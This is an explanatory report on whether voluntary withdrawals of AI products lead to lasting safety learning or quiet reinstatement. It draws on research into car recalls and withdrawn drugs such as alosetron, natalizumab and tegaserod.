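# Whether voluntary pullbacks of AI products lead to lasting safety learning or to later reinstatement

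## What a voluntary pullback is and what would count as learning

On 7 July 2026 Meta released an image generator called Muse Image. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a picture. *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (Axios, 2026) reported objections from privacy advocates and celebrities' representatives. Meta dropped the feature three days after the launch. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, a Reuters report by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, quoted a company statement that the feature had "missed the mark".

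AI companies pull products back like this fairly often, and the pullback usually makes the news. What the company does afterward is harder to see. It may find out what went wrong and change how it works, or it may let the matter drop. Sometimes it brings the product back largely unchanged after public attention has faded.

A pullback is any withdrawal, pause, rollback or restriction of a product that a company has already released or announced for release. It is voluntary if no court or regulator ordered it, even if the company was under heavy pressure. "Recall" is an older and narrower term from product safety law for a formal pullback with a public notice and a duty to offer a repair, replacement, refund or software update. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which defines the law's terms, extends "recall" to AI systems and includes taking a system out of service or "disabling the use" of it.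 In the same article, "withdrawal" covers only measures to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A company that switches off a system its business customers already use has therefore withdrawn it in ordinary speech but recalled it under the Act. The ordinary sense is more useful for comparing cases across countries and industries.

### Forms of pullback

The simplest form of pullback is full withdrawal, where the company removes the product for everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous, gives two examples. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which had begun producing toxic messages, after 16 hours. Meta took down Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days.

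A pause differs from a withdrawal only in what the company says it intends. The two can be technically identical on the day they begin, and a pause with no stated conditions for ending it may become a withdrawal without an announcement.

A rollback replaces the faulty version with an earlier one, on the assumption that the update introduced the fault. O'Brien and colleagues write that when this is uncertain, the developer may have to pull earlier versions too.

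A restriction leaves the product running for some users, in some places or for some purposes. The developer can block particular accounts, cap the number of requests, remove one function or forbid high-stakes uses. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the responses that news articles reported after AI incidents, and separates limits on what a system can do from limits on who may use it and where. Meta removed a capability, whereas a company that closes a chatbot to teenagers leaves the capability intact for everyone else.

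Last, a company can stop selling a product. In 2020, several technology firms announced moratoria on selling face recognition to police. Popchanovska and colleagues put such promises in a separate category because the promises cover sales, not systems already in use, so a police force that bought the software earlier may keep running it. O'Brien and colleagues use "moratorium" more strictly, for a ban on putting a model back into service until an independent review approves. Their kind of moratorium includes a condition for ending it, while a sales moratorium may have an end date, a vague hope of legislation, or neither.

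### How voluntary is voluntary?

The word covers very different situations, which can be graded by how much outside pressure the company faced when it acted:

- Unprompted: the company's own staff or monitoring found the fault, and the company acted before outsiders noticed.
- After criticism: users, researchers or journalists had made the fault public, but no authority had moved.
- Under threat: a regulator, legislator or prosecutor had begun asking questions or signalled action, and the company moved first.
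- Under order: a court or regulator required the change. This is no longer voluntary, but it gives the scale its end point.

Most AI pullbacks called "voluntary" happened after criticism or under threat. The best evidence is *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems by the time of writing, most of them by choice. But they typically made that choice late, in many cases only after someone had discovered the system or its harms, others had gathered evidence, and the criticism had spread. Oregon's Department of Human Services, for example, decided to stop using a tool for screening child-welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. A US senator had also contacted the department with questions about racial bias. Nobody ordered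 the department to stop, and whether it acted after criticism or under threat depends on how much weight one gives the senator's questions.

This record is biased toward pullbacks made under public pressure. Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns, so they found pullbacks that followed campaigns, and incident databases built from news reports have the same bias. A company that quietly removes a bad feature before anyone complains gets no news coverage. Unprompted pullbacks are therefore probably more common than they appear, though how much more common is unknown.

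Orders are easier to identify, but accounts of a pullback can still leave them out. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted the processing of Italian users' data. It gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, remedied several of the violations and resumed the service that spring, while stating that it believed it complied with European privacy law. O'Brien and colleagues cite the block as a sign that developers already have some of the tools for restricting access. Popchanovska and colleagues record the authority's order and the company's block as separate actions, which is better because it shows why the product was withdrawn.

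In the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, voluntary endings came significantly faster than those enforced by courts or government agencies, which often took several years. But some of that gap may have little to do with whether the ending was voluntary. Consumer products were ended faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know of them, and a free-standing chatbot is much easier to drop than an algorithm that a benefits office depends on.

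A voluntary pullback also does not reveal the company's motive. Relatively few of the owners publicly explained their choices, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure and financial forecasts influenced some decisions. Research on physical products suggests something similar. Li, Bapuji and colleagues reviewed 168 studies in *A cross-disciplinary review of product recall research* and found that recall decisions vary with factors such as a chief executive's pay and tenure, and that fear of the consequences can lead managers to delay. In the two middle grades, companies act because of scrutiny, meaning attention from the press, researchers, regulators, courts or campaigners that makes a failure damaging to the company. Scrutiny can fade while the fault remains, so the grade matters for what happens next.

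### What can happen afterwards

Reinstatement is the return of a withdrawn product or function, changed or unchanged, under the same name or another. Four of the six outcomes below are forms of reinstatement. A pullback can have more than one of these outcomes, as when a company breaks a promise by bringing a product back unchanged.

| Outcome | What happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired return | The product comes back after the company has found the cause of the failure and removed or controlled it | Whether the repair holds, and whether later products benefit |
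| Unchanged return | The product comes back essentially as it was | Whether the fault was real and still matters |
| Return under another name | The same technology reappears with a new label, owner or market | How much changed besides the label |
| Return for fewer users | The product comes back for adults only, paying customers only, or some countries only | Whether the remaining users face the same fault |
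| Lasting withdrawal | The product stays away | Why it stays away |
| Lapsed promise | The company stops keeping a public commitment without having met its conditions | Whether anyone notices |

Bringing a product back under another name can look like a trick, and sometimes there is little evidence to suggest otherwise. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would occur, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing." Johnson and colleagues report that another firm, SoundThinking, acquired intellectual property from Geolitica in 2023 and still maintained versions of the algorithms. They contrast this with the response of Epic, a maker of hospital software, after independent investigators found flaws in its model for predicting sepsis. Epic's second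 version used completely different inputs and a different target variable, and the company advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Epic revised the model without withdrawing it, but the changes were specific enough for an outsider to ask whether they answered the criticism.

A pause is meant to fix something, and if the fix works, users get back a product they wanted without the defect, so a return should not automatically count as a failure. Counting every return as a failure would also give companies a reason never to pull a product back.

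Lasting withdrawal is weak evidence of learning. A company may keep a product withdrawn because few people used it or because it cost too much to run, and the same team may then build the same fault into the next one. Institutional learning is a lasting change in how an organisation works that lowers the rate of similar failures, including in later products. Evidence of it must therefore come partly from outside the withdrawn product. Recurrence, meaning a failure of the same kind after the remedy or in a successor product, counts against learning.

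O'Brien and colleagues borrow a distinction from computer security between containment, which limits the damage from an incident, and remediation, which fixes its cause. A pullback is containment, though it may give engineers time for remediation. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend a later review of why the company's earlier checks missed the problem. This review comes closest to institutional learning, because its findings can change how the company tests everything else. A company could easily contain a failure and repair the product without such a review.

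Repairing a system may not answer its critics' objections. Johnson and colleagues point out that many critics object to what a system is for, and that making it more accurate would not satisfy them. A surveillance system that identifies people more reliably may do more harm than one that often fails. The complaint against Meta's tagging feature was about consent, so better pictures would not have resolved it. In such cases, a return counts as repaired only if the company changed the practice people objected to, for instance by asking permission first, and some critics will hold that only abandoning the practice is enough. A promise may then be worth more than a technical fix. A durable commitment is a public promise not to do something, or to do it only on stated conditions, that the company still keeps after attention has faded.

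### Two expectations about learning

Researchers who study organisations have long asked whether companies learn better when they choose to act or when someone forces them to. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) sets out the two opposing answers.

One view is that people who choose to deal with a problem are more committed to solving it and analyse it more thoroughly, whereas an outside order makes them defensive. The company then does what the order requires but keeps the changes separate from how it really operates. Another view is that organisations carry on as before until something disrupts them. An outside mandate does this and prompts a deep search for causes, because managers want no more surprises. A sceptic could add that a company acting on its own may be buying time, since a quick withdrawal ends the bad headlines while the company gives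 up little. Haunschild and Rhee found more learning after voluntary car recalls than after mandated ones, by one measure of later recalls.

Commercial incentives give some reason to doubt that pullbacks lead to lasting learning. A developer that restricts a popular model loses revenue and may lose customers to less careful rivals, as O'Brien and colleagues note, and service contracts that guarantee a minimum running time can create pressure to bring back a dangerous model. Companies may still learn from a pullback, but from the first day they will want to reinstate the model quickly, whatever their engineers have found.

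The harder problem is that the two views contrast free choice with compulsion, and most AI pullbacks are neither. Public criticism might work like a free choice, since the company still decides what to do and can investigate as deeply as it likes, or it might work like an order and put the company on the defensive. When a user publicised harmful advice from Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, a vice-president of the association accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation after an outcry. Johnson and colleagues regard denial followed by retraction as a common pattern. Organisations can therefore become defensive without pressure from a regulator, and a finding about voluntary recalls in the car industry may not apply to a company that acted because of public criticism.

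The two views lead to different predictions. If choosing to pull back makes a company analyze the problem more deeply, companies that did so without an order should later have fewer failures of the same kind, including in their other products. If pulling back voluntarily mostly gives a company more time, products should tend to return when scrutiny drops, with little learned in the meantime.

### Why hosted software is different

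Both expectations developed around physical goods. Most AI products today are hosted, meaning the model runs on the company's servers and users reach it over the internet. A car maker has to find the owners and persuade them to bring their cars in, but the operator of a hosted chatbot can remove a function for every user within minutes and restore it just as fast. The operator can also change the model without telling anyone while keeping the product's name, so the product may not be the same from one week to the next.

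The restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues describe become largely unenforceable if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or if someone has stolen them, because copies then run on other people's machines. Tay and Galactica disappeared so quickly that hardly anyone had built anything on them, but O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to pull models that many other applications rely on.

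For outsiders, though, the largest difference is that a hosted pullback leaves nothing to examine. An independent laboratory can take apart a recalled airbag and compare it with the replacement, but the old version of a hosted model stays on the company's servers, if it survives at all. As Popchanovska and colleagues point out, engineering fixes, retraining and changes in monitoring are mostly recorded in internal documents. A news report that a company has responded does not establish that it did what it announced, or that the measure worked. A company that has learned a great deal may therefore look the same from outside as one that has learned nothing.

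The aviation industry learns from accidents through specialist investigators who publish what they find. That system inspired the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, but the database has to rely mainly on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents had an official response from a developer or deployer since the database began collecting such responses in 2023. According to the paper, media reports generally lack the technical detail that other developers would need to avoid the same mistake. Its main counterexample is the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The researcher Macrae could identify twenty-four sources of risk in that case because it was a transport accident and official investigators had published their reports.

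## Whether voluntary car recalls teach more than ordered ones

The car industry has a complete public record of recalls, which AI companies lack. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has a database that lists the models affected, the number of vehicles and the defect for every safety recall since 1966. Researchers can follow a car maker for decades to see whether its recalls become rarer, and compare its voluntary recalls with those that came after government pressure. Haunschild and Rhee did this with all recalls by makers that sold passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999.

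### Where researchers draw the line

NHTSA can order a recall, but it seldom needs to. According to Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled*, a consumer guide, most car recalls are labeled "voluntary", although many happened because the agency decided to investigate drivers' complaints. A researcher who relied on the label would count many recalls made under government pressure as voluntary.

Astvansh, Wang and Shi (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, apply a stricter rule, for which they cite several earlier studies. They count a recall as voluntary only if NHTSA had opened no investigation into the vehicles before the maker acted. Any other recall is involuntary, even if NHTSA never orders it. Under this rule, 2,122 of the 2,501 recalls in their data, or 85%, were voluntary. The rule applies however dangerous the defect is. Honda's recalls of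 cars with faulty Takata airbags, which could injure or kill, count as voluntary because Honda acted before NHTSA opened an investigation.

By the same rule, an AI pullback made under threat would count as involuntary if the regulator's questions amounted to an investigation. Findings about voluntary car recalls are therefore mainly relevant to AI pullbacks that were unprompted or came after public criticism.

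For some products, voluntary and ordered recalls cannot be compared. In *Is recalling good?*, Bapuji, Crossan and Hora studied toy recalls by 192 companies but could not separate the two kinds, because the US Consumer Product Safety Commission initiates recalls together with the companies and all of them are classified as voluntary.

### How a learning curve works

Haunschild and Rhee used a method that researchers first applied to production. Factories tend to make fewer defective goods as they gain experience, quickly at first and then more slowly. The basic equation is

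y = a × x^(−b)

where x is accumulated experience, y is the present rate of cost or failure, a is the rate when x equals 1, and b is the speed of learning. If b is zero, experience makes no difference.

Suppose experience is the number of recalls a maker has had, and b is 0.32. Each doubling of experience then multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8. A maker that has five recalls a year after its first ten can expect four a year after twenty and 3.2 a year after forty.

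To find out whether one kind of recall teaches more, a researcher splits experience in two:

y = a × V^(−b) × N^(−c)

Here V is the number of past voluntary recalls, N is the number of past involuntary ones, and y is the number of new involuntary recalls each year. For example, a maker might have had ten of each and now have five new involuntary recalls a year. If b is 0.32 and c is 0.074, ten more voluntary recalls would lower the yearly figure to 4, whereas ten more involuntary ones would lower it only to 4.75. These numbers are invented, and published studies use more elaborate models that also account for things like a maker's size and age, but the method mainly depends on comparing b with c.

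Haunschild and Rhee found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from involuntary ones, as measured by a larger fall in later involuntary recalls. They attributed at least part of the difference to shallower learning after involuntary recalls. This supports the view that outside pressure makes companies defensive. In 1983, for example, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that General Motors was trying to avoid a recall by persuading the government that a car was not dangerous if its rear wheel and axle fell off.

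The effect differed between generalist carmakers, which sell a wide range of cars, and specialists, which sell a narrow one. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to any particular company, even within the car industry.

### Careful makers and early recalls

A maker may recall cars voluntarily because it is already careful. A company with good engineers and attentive dealers will find faults early, recall the cars before NHTSA notices, and build better cars in later years anyway. Its voluntary recalls would then precede the improvement without causing it. Statistical controls can remove fixed differences between makers, but they cannot easily account for a new management that becomes more open about defects and better at preventing them at the same time.

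The two kinds of recall also tend to involve different defects. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, examined recalls by the six largest makers from 1980 to 1998. The government tended to start recalls that were larger but less hazardous and involved older models and financially weak firms. Makers were more likely to start the inexpensive ones. So involuntary recalls may teach less because of the cars and firms they involve. Engineers designing next year's car can learn little from a fault in a model that went out of production years ago, and a firm short of money may understand its problem but be unable to afford the fix.

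Involuntary recalls are also an ambiguous measure of learning, because they can fall either when a maker prevents more defects or when it responds to them faster. Suppose a maker's cars develop ten serious defects every year. At first NHTSA opens an investigation into four of them before the maker acts, but later the maker moves faster and NHTSA is first only once. Involuntary recalls have fallen by three quarters, yet the cars are as defective as before. Drivers do benefit, since dangerous cars come off the road sooner, but the maker has learned to manage its regulator, or at best to respond quickly, rather than to prevent defects.

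Recall counts can also mislead in the other direction, because a company that starts looking harder for defects will find more of them. Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, followed 46 carmakers from 1975 to 1999 and found that each additional recall in one year was associated with about 9% more recalls in the next. Rhee's explanation is that detecting one error leads to detecting others. A company making an honest search for faults could therefore appear not to be learning for a year or two.

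Later research has not settled the question. In their main model, Astvansh and colleagues found that makers with more recall experience went on to recall fewer vehicles voluntarily, and they interpreted this as learning. The effect was not statistically significant under an alternative method, and experience had no measurable effect on involuntary recalls, where Haunschild and Rhee had found the improvement. The model combines voluntary and involuntary recalls in a single measure of experience, so it does not repeat Haunschild and Rhee's 2004 test. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a study of the food industry, describes the earlier findings on experience and future recalls as mixed, and counts Haunschild and Rhee's among them.

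### Whether the cars got better

A stronger test needs a measure of quality that does not depend on anyone's decision to recall. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) used two such measures. One was an annual survey by the research firm J.D. Power, which asks owners how many problems they had in the first 90 days with a new car. The other was the number of injuries from accidents caused by a fault in the vehicle rather than by the driver.

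The researchers studied 27 makes belonging to 14 companies from 1995 to 2011. This gave them 459 observations, one per make per year, including 75 with no recall. They measured the size of a make's recalls by dividing the number of vehicles recalled by the number it had sold the year before. They then tested whether a rise in that figure was followed by better reliability the next year, and by fewer injuries and recalls the year after that.

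Reliability improved, and injuries and recalls fell. The improvement in reliability accounted for only part of the fall in injuries and recalls. The reliability survey covered all of a make's new models, including those never recalled, so the improvement extended beyond the defective product. This comes close to institutional learning as defined earlier, and it is the best evidence in this literature that recalls lead to anything more than repairs.

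The effects are modest, though. Kalaignanam and colleagues calculated the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in recall size, which in their data means recalling about four more vehicles for every one the make sold the year before.

| Outcome | Average in the data | Change after a very large increase in recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per 100 new cars | not given in this form | 2.8 fewer |
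| Injuries per million vehicles sold | 69.6 | 6.7 fewer |
| Recalls per year | 7.3 | 0.4 fewer |

These figures are for a make whose models share parts and factories to a typical degree. A second version of the calculation, for a make with an average brand image, gives only 0.6 fewer problems per 100 cars and 3.9 fewer injuries per million. Some of the change may be a return to normal after an unusually bad year, although the model accounts for each make's earlier reliability.

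Car makes with fewer factories, platforms, engine sizes and models improved more, because they could more easily apply lessons from one car to the others. This may help explain why Haunschild and Rhee found a difference between generalists and specialists. But this improvement may not always reflect learning. If five models share a faulty part, replacing it improves all five, even if the company doesn't change how it designs or tests cars. An AI company that runs many products on one underlying model could get the same kind of improvement from a single fix.

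Reliability also rose more when the parent company had more cash and better returns. Rupp and Taylor found that the government's recalls more often involved financially weak firms, so financial strength could explain some of the gap between voluntary and involuntary recalls.

Haunschild and Rhee compared voluntary recalls with ordered ones, but they judged learning by later recalls. Kalaignanam and colleagues used a better outcome measure but did not separate the two kinds of recall in their main analysis. The claim that voluntary recalls make cars safer therefore depends on combining the two studies.

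### Reputation and attention

Rhee's study suggests why some makers learn more than others. In interviews with twelve managers at Buick, Ford, Hyundai and Toyota, those responsible for research and quality control agreed that almost every maker had the money and skill to prevent recalls. A Toyota manager blamed "carelessness or inappropriate resource allocation". A Ford manager said the company was able to fix the cars but took recall disputes to court because it would not admit mistakes. Managers have an interest in saying that their engineers are capable, so the interviews are weak evidence of capability. They are more persuasive evidence that inattention contributed to defects, since blaming carelessness does not flatter the company.

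If the problem is that makers are inattentive, those with the most reason to worry about defects should improve the most. Rhee scored each maker's reputation from 0 to 1 using several years of owners' reports in the magazine *Consumer Reports*, and compared it with the change in recalls from one year to the next. Given the same record the year before, a maker of average reputation had 15% to 20% more severe recalls than one whose reputation was well above or well below average. In Rhee's account, makers with poor reputations can see that they are behind their rivals, makers with good reputations fear losing them, and those in between feel neither pressure strongly.

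Highly regarded carmakers have reason to fear recalls. Rhee cites an earlier study with Haunschild, *The liability of good reputation* (2006), in which recalls hurt these companies more in the market than they hurt other makers. But Kalaignanam and colleagues found that a strong brand made companies complacent. After large recalls, reliability improved at makes with a poor image but not measurably at makes with a good one. Rhee and Kalaignanam's team measured both reputation and improvement differently, which may explain why their findings conflict. Both found that companies with poor reputations learn, but it remains unclear whether prestigious companies do.

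Two senior managers in Rhee's interviews also said that makers concentrate on preventing severe recalls, because customers and analysts hold those against them. Companies may therefore learn mainly to prevent problems that damage them, which are not always the problems that harm users.

### When the press is watching

Astvansh and colleagues tested whether outside attention leads to voluntary recalls. They collected news stories about the safety of 22 car brands from June 2009 to December 2020 and compared each month's number of stories with the number of vehicles the maker recalled the following month, adjusted for its sales. When coverage rose from one story a month to nine, voluntary recalls rose by 75% of their average. The estimated effect per story was 0.229 for voluntary recalls and 0.055 for involuntary ones, and the second figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

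The effect appeared only for negative coverage and only for severe defects, though just 176 of the voluntary recalls involved minor defects. It was weaker for brands whose cars the press rated highly. Posts by members of the public did not have the same effect as news stories, and more posts were not associated with more voluntary recalls in any of the models.

A dangerous car could lead to both more news coverage and more recalls, even if the coverage did not cause the recalls. The researchers therefore used changes in coverage that came from bad news about similar makers. They assumed that a rival's environmental or social scandal would draw reporters to the whole group without giving a maker any other reason to recall its own cars. That assumption is questionable because makers buy parts from the same suppliers, so news of a rival's faulty airbags might lead engineers to check their own.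 The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out such problems, and repeated the analysis with a method that does not need the assumption. The effect of coverage remained, but at 0.044 it was about a fifth as large, so its direction is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. On the smaller estimate, the same rise from one story to nine would increase voluntary recalls by about 14% of their average.

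Many of the voluntary recalls in Haunschild and Rhee's study may have been responses to bad publicity, which changes how we should read their result. Nobody in this literature has checked whether companies learn as much from voluntary recalls that follow a run of hostile stories as from those their own engineers started. That comparison would be the most useful one for this report, since most known AI pullbacks followed hostile stories.

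The result also suggests that if nine stories a month lead to more voluntary recalls than one does, a maker whose coverage drops from nine to one should recall fewer vehicles. That drop might be harmless, because the maker may have dealt with the defects or the stories may only have sped up recalls that were coming anyway. But the model predicts the drop from the change in coverage alone, whether or not the cars are safer. A company whose voluntary action depends on news coverage has not learned to act without it. Astvansh and colleagues looked only one month ahead, so their study cannot show how long any learning lasts. Research on drug makers has examined forgetting more directly.

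Publicity can also discourage voluntary recalls. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) point out in a review of the field that managers who feel threatened may hold back voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and harming their careers. In the study of news coverage, stories that focused on profits and sales were associated with fewer voluntary recalls, although that result was only marginally significant.

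Other recent work examines the decision to recall more than the learning that follows. Jia (2024), in *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, studied 991 US recalls and found that makers decided faster when drivers' complaints closely matched the defect, and more slowly when the complaints were ambiguous. Geng and Shi (2024), in a preliminary paper on China, conclude that makers there recall too few cars. In their model, stronger regulation always makes recalls more likely, while the effect of customer pressure depends on how likely anyone is to detect the defect. A wheel coming off is easier to detect than bad advice from a hosted AI model in private conversations, so the car results may overstate how much customers and reporters can get an AI company to do.

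## How often withdrawn drugs return, and on what terms

A drug maker usually cannot repair a molecule the way a car maker can replace a faulty part, so a withdrawn drug that returns is normally the same substance as before. When it returns, doctors may give it to different patients and monitor them more closely, and researchers may know more about the danger.

Drugs withdrawn because of deaths rarely return to the market. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson examined 83 such prescription medicines in *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths*. Four (5%) came back in the country that had first withdrawn them.

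The researchers searched regulators' databases, World Health Organization lists, medical journals and textbooks for drugs whose documented reasons for withdrawal included death. For each drug, they asked whether doctors could identify the patients most at risk, monitor patients for early signs of harm, and prevent the reaction, and whether the benefits outweighed the harms for the people the drug was meant for. They then used an algorithm to choose one or more of four responses based on the answers: inform patients and let them decide, add a caution to the label, forbid the drug to certain patients, or revoke its licence.

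By this test, 80 of the 83 withdrawals, or 96%, were justified. The algorithm pointed to revocation alone in 62 cases. The 96% figure is a little high because Onakpoya and colleagues also counted as justified 17 withdrawals for which the algorithm allowed either revocation or something milder. Two of the drugs that returned, alosetron for irritable bowel syndrome and sertindole for schizophrenia, come from this group, which makes sense because these drugs might have stayed on sale with a warning.

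The 5% figure is probably too low. The search ended in June 2016, so it misses any later return. The list also omits natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that its maker withdrew in 2005 after two deaths and brought back the next year. Onakpoya and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found every withdrawn product. The study also excludes drugs withdrawn for nonfatal harms, which may return more often. Still, returns would be uncommon even if the study had missed several cases.

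Later research seldom gave anyone a reason to bring a drug back. Scientists ran follow-up studies on 57 of the 83 drugs, and for 52 of them the results supported the link between the drug and the harm. The first such study typically appeared three years after the withdrawal, so regulators and companies tended to act on thin evidence.

Sertindole shows that a drug's return can depend on who pays for the evidence. Reports of side effects had suggested a tenfold increase in the risk of death, and publicly funded research found more heart problems among patients taking it. Studies funded by the manufacturer found no increased risk, and the drug went back on sale. Onakpoya and colleagues found conflicting results for only three drugs, and in each case the studies had different funders.

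Withdrawn drugs stay on sale somewhere else far more often than they return. The same team's wider review, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), covered all harms, fatal or not. Only 43 of the 462 products, about 9%, left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in a single country. Withdrawals were also slow, with a median of six years between the first published report of a harm and the first withdrawal. In 71% of cases, the best evidence available was individual case reports.

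### Alosetron: the same risk for fewer patients

In February 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved alosetron (Lotronex), which treats irritable bowel syndrome in women whose main symptom is diarrhoea. Four patients in the early trials had developed ischaemic colitis, damage to the bowel from reduced blood flow. The FDA and its advisers discussed these cases before approval, but the cases were mild to moderate and cleared up when the patients stopped taking the drug.

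The cases became more serious once many more people were taking the drug. By 1 June the FDA had received eight reports of ischaemic colitis and seven of serious complications of constipation, and three patients had needed surgery. In August the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for a ban. By 10 November there were 70 reports of serious harm, including deaths.

Glaxo Wellcome, the manufacturer, chose to withdraw the drug completely that month. On the scale of outside pressure set out earlier, it acted under threat, but it went further than the regulator wanted. Woodcock (2000), then head of the FDA's drug centre, wrote in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* that the agency had offered a restricted distribution programme, which would have kept the drug available to severely ill patients under close supervision.

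Patients then campaigned to get Lotronex back. According to *Bowel drug to go back on market*, they wrote letters, telephoned and gave public testimony. The company, by now GlaxoSmithKline, then reopened talks and applied to the FDA in December 2001. The FDA approved a restricted return on 7 June 2002. BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002) reported that the agency had never before let a drug back after a safety withdrawal. An FDA official, Victor Raczkowski, said there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it" but that patient demand was strong. Public Citizen, which wanted the drug confined to research, objected that the pharmaceutical industry funded some of the patient groups.

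The evidence of harm had grown in the meantime. When the FDA (2002) announced the drug's return, it counted 84 reports of ischaemic colitis and 113 of serious complications of constipation, with two deaths in each group. It cited no new trial showing that the drug was safer. It argued that a different group of patients would now take it, namely women with severe symptoms, mainly diarrhoea, who had not responded to conventional treatment. Fewer than 5% of irritable bowel syndrome cases are severe. A patient whose illness prevents her from leading a normal life has more to gain from the drug than one with mild symptoms, so the same risk may be worth taking.

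Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme and agree to report serious harms, and the manufacturer had to study how doctors used the drug. The drug returned for fewer users, with controls on a risk that remained.

### Natalizumab: more learned after the return than before

Natalizumab (Tysabri) returned after a much more thorough investigation. The FDA approved it for multiple sclerosis in November 2004, based on one-year results from two trials. Three patients then developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection caused by a common virus that the immune system normally controls. According to *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*, two of the three died, and the maker, Biogen Idec, voluntarily withdrew the drug in February 2005.

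The company began a safety review to find out whether these were isolated cases. Independent specialists examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug for multiple sclerosis, Crohn's disease or rheumatoid arthritis, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) coordinated the laboratory work. NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006) announced on 1 March 2006 that the review had found no new cases. A week later, all twelve members of an FDA advisory panel voted for the drug's return, although five opposed making it a first treatment, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval of Tysabri*. FDA staff had warned beforehand that the risk of PML was "not well quantified".

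In June 2006 the FDA allowed natalizumab (Tysabri) back on the market for patients with relapsing multiple sclerosis who had not done well on other treatments or could not tolerate them. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explained that patients had to take it alone, because too little was known about combining it with other drugs that act on the immune system. A distribution programme called TOUCH controlled every step of the supply. It required prescribers, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients to enrol, according to a company statement carried in BioSpace's *FDA approves the reintroduction of Biogen Idec Inc Massachusetts and Elan Corporation*. The label carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US medicine.

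The FDA acknowledged that more patients would die of the infection (FDAnews, 2006), and more did. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* puts the worldwide incidence at about 4 per 1,000 treated patients and survival among those infected at 70% to 75%. That is roughly one death per 1,000 people treated. The three original cases among about 3,000 patients in the safety review would have suggested an incidence of only 1 per 1,000.

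One reason for the difference is that the risk increases the longer a patient takes the drug. *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* lists three risk factors identified in patients treated after the drug went on sale: antibodies showing past infection with the virus, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and more than two years of treatment. In 2005 the drug had been on general sale for about three months, so few patients outside the trials could have taken it for long, and even a careful review then could not have measured the long-term risk well.

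Doctors can use the risk factors to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Fewer than 0.1 in 1,000 patients without the antibodies develop PML, compared with up to 23 in 1,000 patients with all three risk factors. Patients can take a blood test, repeat it every six months if it is negative, and switch drugs if their risk becomes too high.

It is harder than usual to judge whether recurrence shows a failure to learn here, because the FDA had predicted more cases and required doctors to warn patients about them, and researchers used later cases to work out who was in danger. According to the FDA's *TYSABRI Risk Minimization Action Plan*, TOUCH was meant to assess the risk of PML as well as reduce it. But the programme did not keep up with what researchers learned. Although it enrolled every patient, it could lack the most useful fact about them, their antibody status. *The TOUCH program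 and natalizumab*, a 2016 critique, reported that some doctors did not test for the antibodies, and that TOUCH did not require doctors to report the result to the company or even tell the patient.

### Tegaserod: twelve years away and three years back

Novartis began selling tegaserod (Zelnorm) in the United States in 2002 for irritable bowel syndrome with constipation. It withdrew the drug in March 2007 after the FDA raised concerns about heart attacks, strokes and angina. The case against tegaserod rested on a small number of events in pooled clinical trials. Thirteen of more than 11,600 patients on the drug had one of these events, compared with one of more than 7,000 on placebo, according to a pharmacy blog's report, *Novartis discontinues Zelnorm (tegaserod) over safety concerns* (2007).

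That makes the rate about eight times as high on the drug, but the comparison depends heavily on the single placebo case. Two more events in the placebo group would have cut the ratio to less than three. But tegaserod relieved a condition that is rarely dangerous, so even a small risk of a heart attack was hard to justify.

A *Systematic review* of the heart safety of tegaserod and similar drugs reports that tegaserod made a limited return in July 2007, four months after its withdrawal. Doctors could give it to women under 55 with no particular risk of heart trouble, under a special protocol for treating selected patients with unapproved drugs. European regulators had never approved tegaserod because they decided that its benefits did not outweigh its risks.

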